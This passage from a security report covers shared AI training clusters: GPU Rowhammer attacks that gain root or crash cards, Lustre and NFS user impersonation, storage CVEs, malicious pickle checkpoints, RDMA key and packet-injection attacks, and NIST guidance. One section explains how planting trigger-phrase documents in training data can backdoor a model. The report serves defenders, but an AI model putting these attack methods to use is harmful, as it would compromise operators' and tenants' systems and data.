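The rate on the A5000 is close to the 550,000 flips per GB of Blacksmith, one of the strongest attacks on DDR4 computer memory. The four banks make up only half a gigabyte of the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte of the A5000, but each card's banks behaved similarly, so the rates probably hold for the rest of its memory. With so many flips available, the whole GPUBreach attack on an A6000 without ECC took about a minute, including the search for a usable flip, compared with almost 22 hours using the GPUHammer method.

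The 387 double and 2 triple flips in the table come from tests with ECC off, and ECC could not have repaired them. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack defeats ECC on all four cards, but the team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. The provider that rented out the other three did not offer the option.

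On the A6000 with ECC on, four banks produced 94 errors that the hardware could detect but not repair, about one an hour. For the more vulnerable A5000, the team estimated one every 20 minutes.

Each of these errors stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset. Resets took about 18 minutes on average in a study of cloud nodes that Lin and colleagues cite. If they take that long, an attacker could keep the machine out of use for about 5.5 hours a day. A long training job with even one process on that GPU would have to restart from its last checkpoint after each error.

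The attack can also make a healthy card look defective. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row with one of eight spares in the same bank. When a bank's spares run out, the GPU is flagged as eligible for replacement under warranty. The A6000 reached that point within 18 hours.

### Root with ECC on

ECC mostly limited the attack to crashing the GPU, but the team also gained root in two ways. The first used a triple error, which the ECC hardware miscorrected by changing a fourth bit, as in the example above, and recorded as an ordinary corrected error. The program kept running with a corrupted page table, and the team could then gain root as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU on.

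Only one such error turned up in the four banks. It proves that ECC can fail silently on this card, but a single error is little evidence of how often an attacker would find a usable one elsewhere. The two triple flips on the A5000 suggest that other cards have such errors too.

The second way used double errors, which are much more common. The hardware detects them, but the driver takes about ten milliseconds to stop the program, and the GPU keeps using the corrupted data in the meantime. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in a suitable place in a page-table entry. Ten milliseconds was long enough to overwrite the host's record of the user's rights, but not to carry out the GPUBreach attack on the driver, so the IOMMU stops this version.

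Finding suitable bit flips without crashing the card took about four days on the A6000, and the attack then took less than two minutes. Flips occur in different places on different cards, so the attacker has to return to the same GPU. That would be awkward but possible on a busy cluster with a one-day limit on jobs.

Lin and colleagues also assumed a single tenant, because they had to predict where the driver would place the page tables, and other people's programs on the same GPU could make the prediction wrong. Supercomputers normally meet this condition because they give each job a whole GPU, which is also the practice that best protects against side channels. The attacker in this case targets the host rather than other users of the GPU.

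A customer who already has root on a rented machine gains nothing from this, but could still damage the card.

### Which GPUs are exposed

Hu and colleagues found bit flips in 16 of the 17 A6000 cards they tested, at rates from 233 to more than 4,000 per GB, so the results do not come from one faulty card. The A6000 is a workstation card, but cloud providers rent it out and some research clusters use it.

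Hu and colleagues found no bit flips on eight cards from Ada, the generation after Ampere. GPUThor also produced none on several Ada cards, including the RTX 4090 and the L4 and L40 server cards. It produced none on a laptop RTX 3080 or the A10 either, although both are Ampere GPUs like the vulnerable cards. Neither a card's generation nor its type of memory is therefore enough to tell whether it is safe, and the details of its memory chips probably matter as well.

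Large training clusters mostly use server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips next to the processor. There is little evidence on whether bit-flip attacks work on HBM. The GPUHammer method produced no flips on an A100 in the cloud, which has HBM2e. GPUThor produced none in the 1 GB it tested on an A30, which has the older HBM2. Neither test included an H100.

HBM is not immune to Rowhammer in principle, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found bit flips in HBM2 chips. The GPU tests used methods that researchers had developed for GDDR6, so their failure on HBM doesn't rule out success with other methods. The A6000, for example, seemed to have only two flips per bank in 2025, but a year later the figure was more than 14,000.

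HBM3, the memory in the H100, has ECC inside each memory chip. GPUHammer suggests that this probably hides single bit flips from any test, so bits may have flipped even if a run shows no errors. Attacks on DDR5 computer memory, which also has ECC inside its chips, have flipped enough bits at once to get past it.

Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can also respond to a detected error by stopping only the affected program instead of everything on the GPU, which would weaken the crashing attack. This would not help against a silent triple error, because the system-level ECC on these GPUs has the same limit as on the A6000. The GPUThor paper's warning about server GPUs therefore depends on someone causing such flips on one of them, which nobody has done.

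For now, Rowhammer is a much smaller threat to a cluster of A100s or H100s than a stolen password or a flaw in the container toolkit. This isn't true of a shared university cluster of A6000s.

### What operators can do

Nvidia published new advice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web, a few days before the GPUThor paper came out. The researchers planned to release their code on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, told its member sites that Nvidia advises turning on system-level ECC and the IOMMU together, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing which users share GPUs. For work that needs more assurance, Nvidia recommends its data-centre products.

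OSG tells sites not to treat ECC as a complete defence, and to start with shared machines that have GDDR6 cards and let users run any program. Rowhammer on GPUs has no CVE, so scanning for known CVEs will not find it.

The advice on the IOMMU is sound but incomplete. According to OSG, Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to root on the host. That is true of the attack that uses double errors, but the attack that uses a triple error worked with the IOMMU on. Better checks in the driver could close that route and would be much cheaper than new hardware. GPUBreach recommends that the driver treat everything it receives from the GPU as untrusted, copying and checking each value before use.

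Monitoring should catch a clumsy attacker, because thousands of corrected errors on one card within a few hours are hard to explain as normal wear. But the GPU's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and monitoring for retired rows would miss a silent triple error, because the GPU doesn't retire a row in response. Ordinary users can also read the counter, and GPUThor used it to detect when its hammering had worked.

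Giving users who distrust each other separate GPUs protects their data from direct tampering. Some forms of sharing also make the known attacks harder. GPUBreach does not work when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because that setup turns off a memory feature the attack needs. Lin and colleagues had not tested whether the attack works across MIG partitions, which exist mainly on server GPUs.

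The researchers also propose changes that only Nvidia or the memory makers can make. The simplest is for the driver to keep page tables permanently away from users' data, so that a program can't hammer the rows next to them. Nvidia could do this in software on existing cards. It would not protect other data, such as another user's model weights. Hu and colleagues warn that rows with neighbouring addresses are often not physically adjacent, so the driver would need to know the memory's physical layout. The driver could also place page tables at random, which would make them harder to target.

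Another idea is to store a short cryptographic code with each page-table entry, so the GPU can refuse an entry that has changed. Unlike ECC, this would catch any number of bit flips. A stronger ECC would also help but would use more memory and bandwidth.

The most thorough remedy is to prevent the flips. Newer memory standards include refresh management, which gives chips extra time for refreshes when activity is high, and per-row counting, in which the chip counts each row's activations and requests a refresh before any count is high enough to cause flips. However, Hu and colleagues cite work showing that CPUs with DDR5 memory never send the refresh-management commands that the memory supports. Owners also can't add counting to chips that lack it, and the chips on a graphics card are soldered to the board, which makes them hard to replace.

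## How does data leak or get altered through shared storage and the fast network?

Some leaks from the parallel file system and the fast network require only an ordinary account. Others require root on a compute node, which an attacker may have gained through a container flaw or by flipping bits in GPU memory.

### How the storage servers learn who is asking

Lustre stores the names, owners and permissions of all files on a metadata server, and their contents on other servers. When a program opens a file, its node sends the metadata server the program's user ID, which the server cannot verify by default.

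The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genome research centre, ran into this problem when it wanted to offer Lustre storage to cloud tenants who had root on their own machines. Holland (2024) warned in *Experiences in providing secure multi-tenant Lustre access to OpenStack* that such a tenant "could impersonate any user". He compared Lustre with version 3 of NFS, the Network File System, which many clusters use for home directories. NFS also sends user numbers without authentication by default, and Oracle's *NFS Authentication and Encryption Options* warns that anyone with root on a client (a machine that mounts the file system) can easily exploit this.

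Suppose tenant 5001, from the earlier example, has a checkpoint that only its owner may read, and tenant 5002 uses a kernel flaw to become root on another node.

If the servers treat root on any node as root of the whole file system, an attacker with root on one node can read, modify or delete every file, according to Lustre Wiki's *Setting up Lustre Security*. Root squashing prevents this. The servers replace root's user number, 0, with an unprivileged one, 65534 by default, so the attacker's request for a checkpoint fails.

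But the attacker can also start a program as user 5001. The node then sends that number, and the servers return the checkpoint because the request seems to come from its owner. The attacker could overwrite it the same way. Root squashing has no effect here, since no request comes from user 0.

### Node maps, subdirectories and keys

A Lustre node map is a set of rules that the servers apply to a group of nodes. Node maps were originally meant to let several sites with clashing user IDs share one file system (Buisson, 2025, *Changing nodemap membership paradigms*). Administrators now also use them to separate tenants.

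The Lustre Collective's *Practical Multi-Tenancy for HPC/Cloud in 2026* (2026) describes a set-up in which each tenant has its own nodes and its own range of 100,000 user numbers. The servers add 100,000 to every user number from tenant 1's nodes and 200,000 to every user number from tenant 2's. The victim, user 5001 on tenant 1's nodes, therefore owns the checkpoint as user 105,001. If the attacker claims to be user 5001 on one of tenant 2's nodes, the servers treat them as user 205,001 and deny access. If the attacker claims to be user 105,001 instead, the servers can reject the number because it is outside the tenant's range.

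A subdirectory mount goes further by exposing only tenant 2's directory to tenant 2's nodes, as if it were the entire file system, so the attacker can't even list the victim's files. Sanger combined subdirectory mounts with a simpler mapping that gave all of a tenant's users the same ID on the servers. Holland called the overhead insignificant.

Some machines still need full rights. *Lustre Nodemap Update* (Vef, 2025) describes one setting that keeps root as root and another that leaves user numbers unchanged, and explains that the two together are meant for servers and administrators' own machines. An administrator who turns on both for a tenant's nodes, without giving the tenant its own range, removes the protection.

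All of this works only if each node belongs to one tenant. On a traditional cluster, any node can run anybody's job, so all compute nodes share one node map and the attack on user 5001 succeeds. Kubernetes clusters that mix tenants' containers on one node have the same problem. According to The Lustre Collective, separation there depends entirely on the container software.

Lustre also recognises nodes by their network addresses, which a user with root can change. According to Buisson, an address can be trusted if users don't have root on the nodes or if the nodes must authenticate with a key. With Lustre's shared-secret keys, the servers look up the key for the tenant at that address and refuse any node that doesn't have it. The attacker on tenant 2's node can take one of tenant 1's addresses but is refused without tenant 1's key.

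Shared keys identify only nodes, so root on one of tenant 1's nodes can still impersonate any other user in tenant 1. Kerberos, a login system, addresses this with a central server that issues tickets, which are temporary proofs of identity, to both nodes and users. If Lustre requires these tickets, root cannot act as user 5001 without that user's ticket. Root can still steal the tickets of users who are working on the node at the time, but not those of users who have never used it.

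Few sites seem to use Kerberos with Lustre. Buisson (2023) reports in *Lustre Kerberos Update* that when Lustre's developers revived the Kerberos code around 2016, it barely compiled and crashed when in use. In 2023 he had similar worries about little-used code. The developers have since added regular tests. He reported that authentication alone did not reduce bandwidth but slowed metadata operations, such as opening files, by 5 to 10%. Kerberos tickets expire, so a site has to renew them for jobs that wait or run for days.

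Buisson has more recently proposed letting a node's key determine which tenant it belongs to, regardless of its address. This would make it easier to move nodes between tenants and could eventually let several tenants mount their own directories on one node. In 2026, The Lustre Collective still listed the lack of strong tenant authentication as a gap. Even once the feature is available, someone with root on a shared node could probably collect the keys of all the tenants using that node.

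### A machine that should not be there

The same weakness lets a machine outside the cluster mount the file system. Without authentication, the machine needs only a connection to the storage network and the names of the file system and its management server. The machine's owner has root on it and can claim any user ID. An attacker could also get in by breaking into a researcher's workstation that is cabled to the storage network.

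Buisson adds that such a machine can also join as a server. This seems worse, because Lustre spreads files over its storage servers, so a false one might receive pieces of other people's new files. Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine could also send forged packets on the fast network. They advise sites not to mount a file system outside its security boundary unless its protocol authenticates users.

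IBM Storage Scale has similar tools for clusters that share storage. It can translate user and group numbers between clusters and squash root from a remote cluster, according to IBM's *Remote user access to a GPFS file system* (GPFS is the product's older name). This protects the home cluster from a remote cluster's administrators, but not from an attacker who has root on one of its own nodes.

### Flaws in the storage software

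Flaws in storage software can let users bypass access controls even when the system is configured correctly. In Lustre, for example, two mistakes combined to create CVE-2023-51786, which let ordinary users open files that their user and group IDs should have blocked. Eviden's *EXAScaler and Lustre User Namespace Security Exploit* (2024) proposed a severity of 8.5 out of 10 and reported no known attacks. Subdirectory mounts and node maps limited the exposure to files in the part of the file system that a user's node could access.

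The quick fix was to turn off user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets a person be root inside a container while remaining an ordinary user outside it. But containers that start without administrator rights often depend on this feature, and EGI's *HIGH risk vulnerability in Lustre* (2024) noted that turning it off might not suit nodes whose users need such containers. The full fix required upgrading every client as well as the metadata servers.

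A more recent flaw in the standard Linux NFS server, CVE-2025-12801, let a machine with permission to mount one part of a shared directory reach any other part of it, regardless of file permissions or root squashing, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-12801* (2026). Administrators who relied on subdirectories to separate tenants over NFS would have had much less separation than their configuration suggested.

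The worst recent flaws in Storage Scale are in its management software. stack.watch's *IBM Storage Scale* lists a secret token hard-coded in the web interface, which used it to communicate between nodes. Anyone who extracts the token from one copy of the software has it for the others. The interface could also write the administrator's password to its log, according to IBM's *Security Bulletin* on the web interface. Versions 5.2.3.9 and 6.0.1.1 fix the password leak, and the token is in versions up to the ones just before them. Until the software is upgraded, blocking users from the management network would keep most of them away from the interface.

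stack.watch also lists CVE-2025-36104, which let a logged-in user obtain sensitive information from files that the site shared over SMB, the Windows file-sharing protocol. Data-transfer nodes often offer SMB so that people can open results on their office computers. Files with good protection on the cluster may therefore be easier to read through this side entrance.

Requiring keys protects storage only if the software handles them securely. Ceph, an open-source storage system common in Kubernetes clusters, encrypted its login tickets without checking for tampering. OSV's *CVE-2025-30156* explains that an attacker who had one low-privilege key and could watch the login traffic could forge credentials for the whole storage cluster. Versions 19.2.6 and 20.2.4 fix this.

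### Leaks without any flaw

Most everyday leaks require neither root access nor a software bug. On many Linux systems, everyone can read new files unless the owner changes the default. To share results with a colleague, users often open a whole directory to everyone because that is quicker than asking an administrator for a new group. Lincoln Laboratory avoids this by preventing users from opening their files to everyone.

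Data leaks especially easily from scratch storage because users from many projects write to the same space, often in a hurry, and nobody reviews what they leave behind.

On Linux, anyone who can enter a directory can see the size, owner and time of last change of a file in it, even if they cannot read the file. Guo and colleagues list this metadata as a possible leak of sensitive information. A file name can reveal a customer, a disease or an unannounced product. File size can reveal how large a model is. A model with 16-bit weights takes two bytes per weight, so a 140 GB file probably holds a model of about 70 billion weights. The times at which new checkpoints appear show how fast the training is going.

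Users can easily get the fix wrong, because they have to restrict access to the directory as well as the files in it, and do the same for every copy of the data.

Some of those copies are on the compute nodes' own disks. Guo and colleagues describe burst buffers, fast storage that holds a job's input before it starts and its output until the slower file system can take it. When the buffer is a disk inside the node, parts of a dataset or checkpoint can remain there after the job ends. A copy usually gets the default permissions of whoever made it, so the copy of a private file may be public. Jobs can delete their own copies, but a job that crashes often never reaches that step, so a script that the scheduler runs at the end of every job is more reliable. Rebooting the node would not remove the copies, because a reboot clears memory but not disks.

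### Altered datasets and checkpoints

An attacker who can write to shared storage can also change what a model learns. The Apertus training text files average about 22 GB, so a few hundred extra documents in one file would be hard to notice. If those documents repeatedly pair a rare phrase with some behaviour, the trained model may show that behaviour whenever the phrase appears and seem normal otherwise.

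The attacker can do this without root if a large project group can write to the dataset's directory, since one stolen login from the group is enough. Making finished datasets read-only is an easy defence against ordinary accounts, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can act as the datasets' owner. Tools that record every version of a dataset also help, but they need patching too. Before version 1.77.0, one of these tools, lakeFS, had a flaw in the part that keeps data on a local disk, which let authenticated users read and write files outside their own storage area, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-26187* (2026).

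Checkpoints are more dangerous than datasets because loading one can run a program. Many AI tools save data with Python's pickle module. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions can call almost any function on the machine. An attacker who can replace a colleague's checkpoint, or persuade the colleague to download one, can run code with the colleague's rights as soon as the file loads. That code can read the colleague's private files and login keys and use the job's GPUs. On a team that shares checkpoints, one infected file may spread from one member's account to the next.

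PyTorch, the most widely used framework for training models, has by default loaded only weights and a short list of simple data types since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Earlier versions offered this restricted mode as an option, but a flaw in it, CVE-2025-32434, allowed a specially crafted file to run code anyway. Users who chose that mode were exposed until they upgraded.

Training checkpoints often contain more than weights, such as settings and optimizer state. Some of these objects aren't on the list of permitted objects, so users tend to turn the restriction off. That is reasonable for their own files but dangerous for files that someone else can write to.

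The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files contain no code for the loading program to execute. Each file starts with a list of its arrays, giving their names, shapes and positions, and the rest is plain numbers. The format suits finished models well, and teams can also use it for the weights in a training checkpoint and save the remaining state as plain data.

A safetensors file with altered weights loads just like the original. To detect a change, users need a digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the entire file), stored where the attacker can't replace it.

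### Why nobody checks everything

Guo and colleagues recommend hashing to monitor data integrity, and it works well on a small scale. If the file system delivers 10 GB per second to the checking program, hashing the 63 TB of Apertus text would take under two hours, a short delay before a three-month training run.

Checking a whole file system with hashes is slow because it requires reading every byte. If the storage holds 10 petabytes and can deliver 100 GB per second, reading it all takes about 28 hours, provided no other job uses the storage. With a tenth of the bandwidth, it takes more than 11 days, and many files will have changed by then. Most of these changes are legitimate, because jobs write new output all the time. A different hash shows only that a file has changed, so somebody would still have to find out whether the owner intended the change.

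Scanning for malware requires just as much reading and has other problems. Guo and colleagues point out that existing scanners are mostly built for single machines, can't scan a petabyte at a useful speed, and slow down running jobs. They suggest scanning files when users write them and again later in batches. However, scanners look mainly for known malicious programs and are unlikely to recognise a poisoned paragraph or a slightly changed weight. It makes more sense to protect the few files that should never change and whose loss would do the most damage, such as the final dataset and the released weights, particularly where no backup exists.

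### Memory keys on the fast network

Nodes exchange gradients, and often file data, through RDMA. To let another machine use a piece of its memory, a program registers that piece with its network card and gets back a 32-bit memory key. The program sends the key and the memory address to the other machine, which includes both in its requests. The card then reads or writes the memory directly.

Anyone with a valid key, the right address and a suitable connection can read or write remote memory over RDMA, because neither the remote processor nor its operating system takes part. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes this as suitable for trusted HPC clusters but risky in public clouds. A leaked key, or one that covers too much memory, can let one tenant read or corrupt another's data. Xing and Hsu cite earlier work showing that RDMA can't produce the audit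 trail an investigator would need afterwards.

The requests carry their keys unencrypted, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy them. An attacker can also try to guess a key. A wrong guess normally breaks the connection, which would make it slow to search through four billion possible keys, but older network cards often issued keys in a predictable order. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) found that many in-memory storage systems increased the risk by registering a few very large memory regions, so there were fewer keys to guess and each one gave access to more data.

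InfiniBand has a second mechanism, partitions. A program called the subnet manager gives each network port one or more partition numbers. Every packet carries one of these numbers, and the receiving card drops packets from partitions it does not belong to. Nodes that are limited members of a partition can communicate with full members, such as storage servers, but not with each other.

Network partitions can separate tenants well if each tenant has its own nodes and the operator updates the partitions whenever a node moves to another tenant. By default, all nodes are in the same partition, so tenants are not separated. The partition number is not secret, so the protection depends on the network cards and switches that check it. Switches are a safer place for the check, because an attacker with root on a node may be able to tamper with that node's card.

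### ReDMArk and the attacks after it

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad study of how these mechanisms fail. It showed that attackers could gain unauthorised access to memory and block other users' connections on the InfiniBand-type networks of the time. Taranov (2021) counted ten vulnerabilities under four assumptions about the attacker, which the team turned into six working attacks. The team also proposed eight countermeasures, several of which operators could have used on existing networks.

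Part of the problem is how a network card matches packets to connections. A packet needs the number of the receiving connection and a sequence number close to the one the card expects. Both numbers are 24 bits long, and neither is cryptographically secret. The packet does not include the number of the connection that sent it.

*NeVerMore* (2022) used packet injection to attack software that gives computers access to remote solid-state drives. The attacker needs an ordinary account on the same machine as the victim, and can then insert packets into any connection on that machine's network card, including the kernel's. The operating system prevents this on ordinary network connections by not letting unprivileged users build their own packets. Earlier injection tools required administrator rights.

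The attack in *NeVerMore* also succeeded against RDMA traffic over Ethernet protected by IPsec, a standard for encrypting network packets. The forged packets come from the same machine as the victim's, so they pass through the same encryption. Giving each job whole nodes prevents the attack. On shared nodes, an attacker needs less access for it than for impersonating a user to the storage servers.

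Recent work has focused more on slowing other tenants down than on reading their data. A network card keeps details of connections and registered memory regions in a small, fast memory. If one tenant creates too many connections or regions, the card has to fetch every tenant's details from main memory, which is much slower. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) demonstrated such attacks from inside containers that get RDMA access through Nvidia's Kubernetes software. The attacks leak no data, but they can delay any training run that uses the node.

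*MTRDMA* (2026) limits how many connections and memory regions each tenant may create. In its tests, the victim lost 94.5% of its performance during the attack without these quotas and 0.08% with them. The quotas are enforced in a software layer between the program and the network card, so they work better for a provider that controls its tenants' software environment than for a cluster where users bring their own. Splitting one card into several virtual cards, a common way to share it, does not isolate performance by itself.

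### Why the traffic is usually unencrypted

Encryption would stop an eavesdropper from reading data and memory keys, but most clusters do without it. InfiniBand and RDMA over Ethernet have no built-in encryption, as *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes for the Ethernet version. Software can't easily add it because RDMA is designed to keep the processor out of the transfer. The network card has to do the encryption, which adds expense, uses more power or slows transfers. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) reported that IPsec still did not support RDMA. NIST's overlay for HPC systems makes some allowance for unencrypted traffic inside the cluster.

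An attacker with an ordinary account can't easily read other people's network traffic, because switches deliver each packet only to its destination. Doing so requires control of a switch, a tap on a cable, or root on a machine that relays traffic, such as a Lustre router. Sanger gave each tenant its own virtual routers partly so that breaking into one would not directly expose another tenant's files.

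Better keys are the lowest-overhead defense against these attacks. Network cards can issue keys at random, and programs can register small memory regions for a short time, so a stolen key soon stops working. Separating each tenant's connections on the card also prevents a key from working on another tenant's connection. These measures don't stop an eavesdropper who acts while a key is still valid.

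In sRDMA, designed by Taranov and colleagues, programmable network cards encrypt each message and add a code that reveals tampering, using secret keys that the two sides share. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* proposes moving the whole storage client to such a card. The host would then never handle the keys, so someone with root access there would find it harder to misuse them. However, the card would become a valuable target, and its software would also need patching.

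The Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that includes AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, published version 1.0 of its specification in June 2025. The specification describes a successor to today's RDMA over Ethernet for large AI and HPC networks, with an optional security layer that encrypts packets and detects altered or replayed ones. A group of nodes, such as those running one job, shares a key from which their network cards derive the others they need, so a card doesn't have to store a separate key for each of thousands of partners. The group key separates jobs from one another, but a node could probably pose as another member of its group.

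The layer is optional, so its value will depend on whether operators turn it on and how much it slows their clusters. Clusters with older network cards can't get it through a software update. In the meantime, Lustre offers encryption in its own software. Its shared-key modes range from only authenticating clients to encrypting all traffic with the servers. Users can also encrypt files before sending them from the node. This protects the data from storage administrators too, but not from anyone with root access on the node where the program uses the decrypted data.

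### Which leaks need root

| Leak or change | Least access the attacker needs | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading open files, or the names and sizes of private ones | Any account | Closed directories by default |
| Reading copies left on a node's disk | A later job on that node, if permissions are loose | Clearing the disk after each job |
| Running code through a checkpoint | Write access to a file the victim loads | Formats without instructions |
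| Inserting packets into RDMA connections | Any account on the victim's machine | Whole nodes for each job |
| Slowing a neighbour's network card | A program or container on the same machine | Quotas, or whole nodes |
| Posing as another user to the storage servers | Root on one node | Kerberos; node maps and keys between tenants |
| Mounting the file system from outside | Root on any machine connected to the storage network | Keys for every node |
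| Reading other nodes' traffic | Control of a switch, cable or relaying machine | Encryption |

Requiring root protects less than the table suggests, because new ways for ordinary users to get it keep appearing. In 2026 the Linux flaw Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) allowed any local user to become root and to break out of containers. DDN, a large supplier of Lustre systems, told customers in its *Technical Support Bulletins* (2026) that the flaw affected all its products. In May OSG (2026) warned of a separate flaw in Linux's software for mounting SMB shares, which gave ordinary users root in some configurations. Until administrators patch such a flaw, an attacker with a stolen student login can use it to do what the table lists as requiring root.

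IBM's *Security Bulletin* rates Copy Fail 7.8 out of 10 for Storage Scale systems and lists local access as a requirement for an attack. Tenants normally have no accounts on storage servers, so patching the compute nodes is more urgent.

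## What do the NIST reference architecture and control overlay ask for?

American supercomputing centres have long had to adapt rules written for office computers, and each has done so differently. They have rarely shared their approaches. According to Guo's *NIST HPC Security Working Group* (2024), institutions often work in isolation, have different legal obligations and consider some of the information too sensitive to publish.

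NIST SP 800-223, published in February 2024, describes the four zones of a high-performance computing system, the threats to each and a set of good practices. Guo and colleagues intended it as a conceptual guide and a common starting point. The control overlay, SP 800-234, released on 4 May 2026, is a checklist that an auditor can go through item by item.

### What the 2024 guide recommends

Guo and colleagues advise sites to build several separate physical networks. Administrators use the management network to configure the nodes and to reach a small controller in each one, which can switch the node on or off or install a new operating system even when the node no longer responds. A fast network links the compute nodes to each other and to the storage. Sites can add a third network for users who log in to their nodes. Each network has its own private range of addresses and connects only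 the machines that need it, which makes traffic easier to monitor. If one network fails, administrators can use another to find out why.

Separating networks is meant to prevent break-ins like the one at Fugaku, where intruders got from a public status page into the network staff use to run the machine. It does not isolate tenants from one another, because all their jobs use the same fast network.

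Guo and colleagues also recommend sanitising nodes between jobs, for example by resetting the GPUs, rebooting the node, checking its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and checking that critical files have not changed. Their examples do not include wiping the node's local disk. A node that fails a health check should be rebooted or taken out of service. The node does no work during these steps, and Guo and colleagues tell sites to weigh sanitisation against keeping the machine busy.

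Many storage systems encrypt all their data in the same way. That protects the data if somebody steals a disk, but not from other users, because the system decrypts a file for any user who appears to have permission to read it. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend a separate key for each user or group where possible, so that even an administrator can't read the files. This should also weaken the impersonation attack on Lustre. The servers would still send the checkpoint to an attacker who claims to be user 5001, but the attacker could not decrypt it without that user's key. However, every job needs its key on the node, and somebody has to manage all the keys.

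They have mixed views on containers, which can bring in vulnerable software that auditing tools don't see. A site can train users to build their programs with its own libraries, which often run faster. It can also check who supplied a container and limit the directories, network connections and kernel functions that the container can use. Guo and colleagues warn that a flaw in the container runtime, the software that starts containers, can let an attacker gain extra privileges. Seven months later, Nvidia fixed the first of the container toolkit flaws, which allowed this kind of attack.

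Security tools can slow a cluster down, so sites should measure the slowdown and decide whether it is acceptable. Guo and colleagues also advise against using one set of rules for every machine, because a login node that faces the internet needs different protection from a storage server that users never log in to. The overlay adopts this approach.

### How the overlay is built

NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains more than a thousand controls, on subjects from user accounts to fire protection. No system needs them all, so NIST also publishes baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline, which has 287 controls and is for systems where a breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.

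The overlay adds one more control, AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. NIST otherwise requires it only for high-impact systems, but HPC sites may set the limit higher than an office would.

The overlay adds text to tailor 60 of these 288 controls. This text is either guidance on applying the control to a cluster or background discussion, and it can cover the whole system or a single zone. Only 12 controls in the draft have text for particular zones, although Guo and colleagues present the zones as a way to protect each part of the machine without slowing the others.

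The other controls, about four in five, apply to a cluster exactly as they do to an office system, so the 60 are only part of what a site must do. Most of the 60 address cases where the general rule fits a cluster badly, and many loosen that rule.

The descriptions of individual controls below follow the May 2025 draft. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) keeps the moderate baseline and still tailors 60 controls, but the wording of individual controls may differ.

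### Logins and sessions

AC-2, on account management, makes the clearest use of the zones because it sets who may enter each one. An auditor can now ask a Slurm site for the optional login module that blocks users from nodes the scheduler has not assigned to them, or for a similar control.

Under AC-17(4), administrators should enter the management zone by a route that does not overlap with those users take. They should also run their own calculations from a separate ordinary account, not as root.

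Everyone must use multi-factor authentication to enter the system, such as a password and a code from a phone. They can then move between nodes without a second factor as long as they keep the same identity, and changing identity should require one again. This is sensible for people who log in normally, but it doesn't stop someone who already has root on a node.

IA-11 normally requires users to prove their identity again after a set time or event. On a cluster, this can interrupt a long download or a debugging session, and it makes no sense for a job that runs for days without its owner present. Guo and colleagues say that sites often set the interval to infinity, and they suggest a screen lock on the user's own computer as a compensating control. A screen lock stops a stranger at the desk, but not malware that is already using the open connection. Administrators must still re-authenticate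 as normal in the management zone.

A site can meet the rules on inactive sessions without killing users' programs. It can teach users to start their work in a tool such as tmux, which keeps programs running after the connection closes, and then log out idle users.

### Accelerators and the internal network

SC-4 covers data that one user leaves behind for the next in shared parts of a system. For the computing zone, the overlay adds one sentence recommending that sites clear user data from accelerators before giving them to another user. This is the document's only guidance on shared GPUs, so sites have to work out which of the GPU's memories to clear and how to check that the clearing worked. This matters because the LeftoverLocals leak was in a small memory that an operator could easily overlook.

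The sentence also covers only tenants who use a GPU one after another, not those who share it simultaneously through MIG, MPS or time-slicing.

SC-8 requires protection for data in transit. The overlay keeps this requirement for traffic from outside, but Guo and colleagues write that encrypting internal connections "may not be practical at this time". As a compensating control, sites can use private networks whose addresses are unreachable from outside. This keeps outsiders away from the traffic, but not another tenant's job that is already running on the network. CA-9 also assumes that internal traffic can be trusted, since it treats all four zones as one component and connections between a user's processes on different nodes as authorised.

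Guo and colleagues expect internal encryption to become feasible as hardware improves. The Ultra Ethernet specification, published a month after their draft, includes optional encryption on the network card. A site buying a new network may therefore have less reason to use the exception than one running an older cluster.

### Scanning, logging and patching

A site would normally check its files regularly to meet three controls: SI-3 for malware, SI-7 for unauthorised changes and RA-5 for known flaws. Reading a whole parallel file system is rarely practical. Many nodes mount the same files, so a standard tool on every node would also scan the same data repeatedly.

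Guo and colleagues prefer scanning for malware while programs run. They also expect protection on the computers users connect from, so that data is clean before it reaches the cluster. This works for files that a researcher uploads from an office PC, but it does not cover data that arrives straight from the internet, like the web crawls that people started inside CSCS.

The limit on SI-7 matters more for AI because training data and checkpoints usually belong to users. The control's integrity checks apply only to the system's own software, firmware and information, not to files that users install or manage. A site could therefore follow the overlay in full and have no way to detect that somebody had replaced a model's weights. The exemption even covers finished datasets and released models, which should never change.

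RA-5 allows a site to scan for vulnerabilities on one of many identical nodes, or in one copy of the image that diskless nodes boot from. This finds an outdated library as well as scanning every node would, but it misses a node that an attacker has altered or a forgotten test machine.

The AU-2 control has sites decide which events to log. Thousands of nodes running one job may all record the same event, and the volume can slow the system or overflow the log storage. Sites should therefore remove duplicates, and they can log less where the risk is tolerable. The management zone has the highest priority for logging, followed by the access zone, then storage and compute nodes. Guo and colleagues warn against cutting records of administrators' actions to save space, as they consider these records more important than most others.

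That order suits attacks in which intruders log in and then look for a route to the servers, but it suits attacks on GPUs poorly, because a surge of memory errors from a Rowhammer attack, or a container gaining access to the host's files, appears first on a compute node.

SI-2 requires sites to install security updates within a time they set themselves. Guo and colleagues note that vendors' schedules can delay updates and that a job may run past the deadline, which needs "special handling". They don't say what that should be, though the usual answer is to limit job length. Meanwhile, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, according to a measure cited in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

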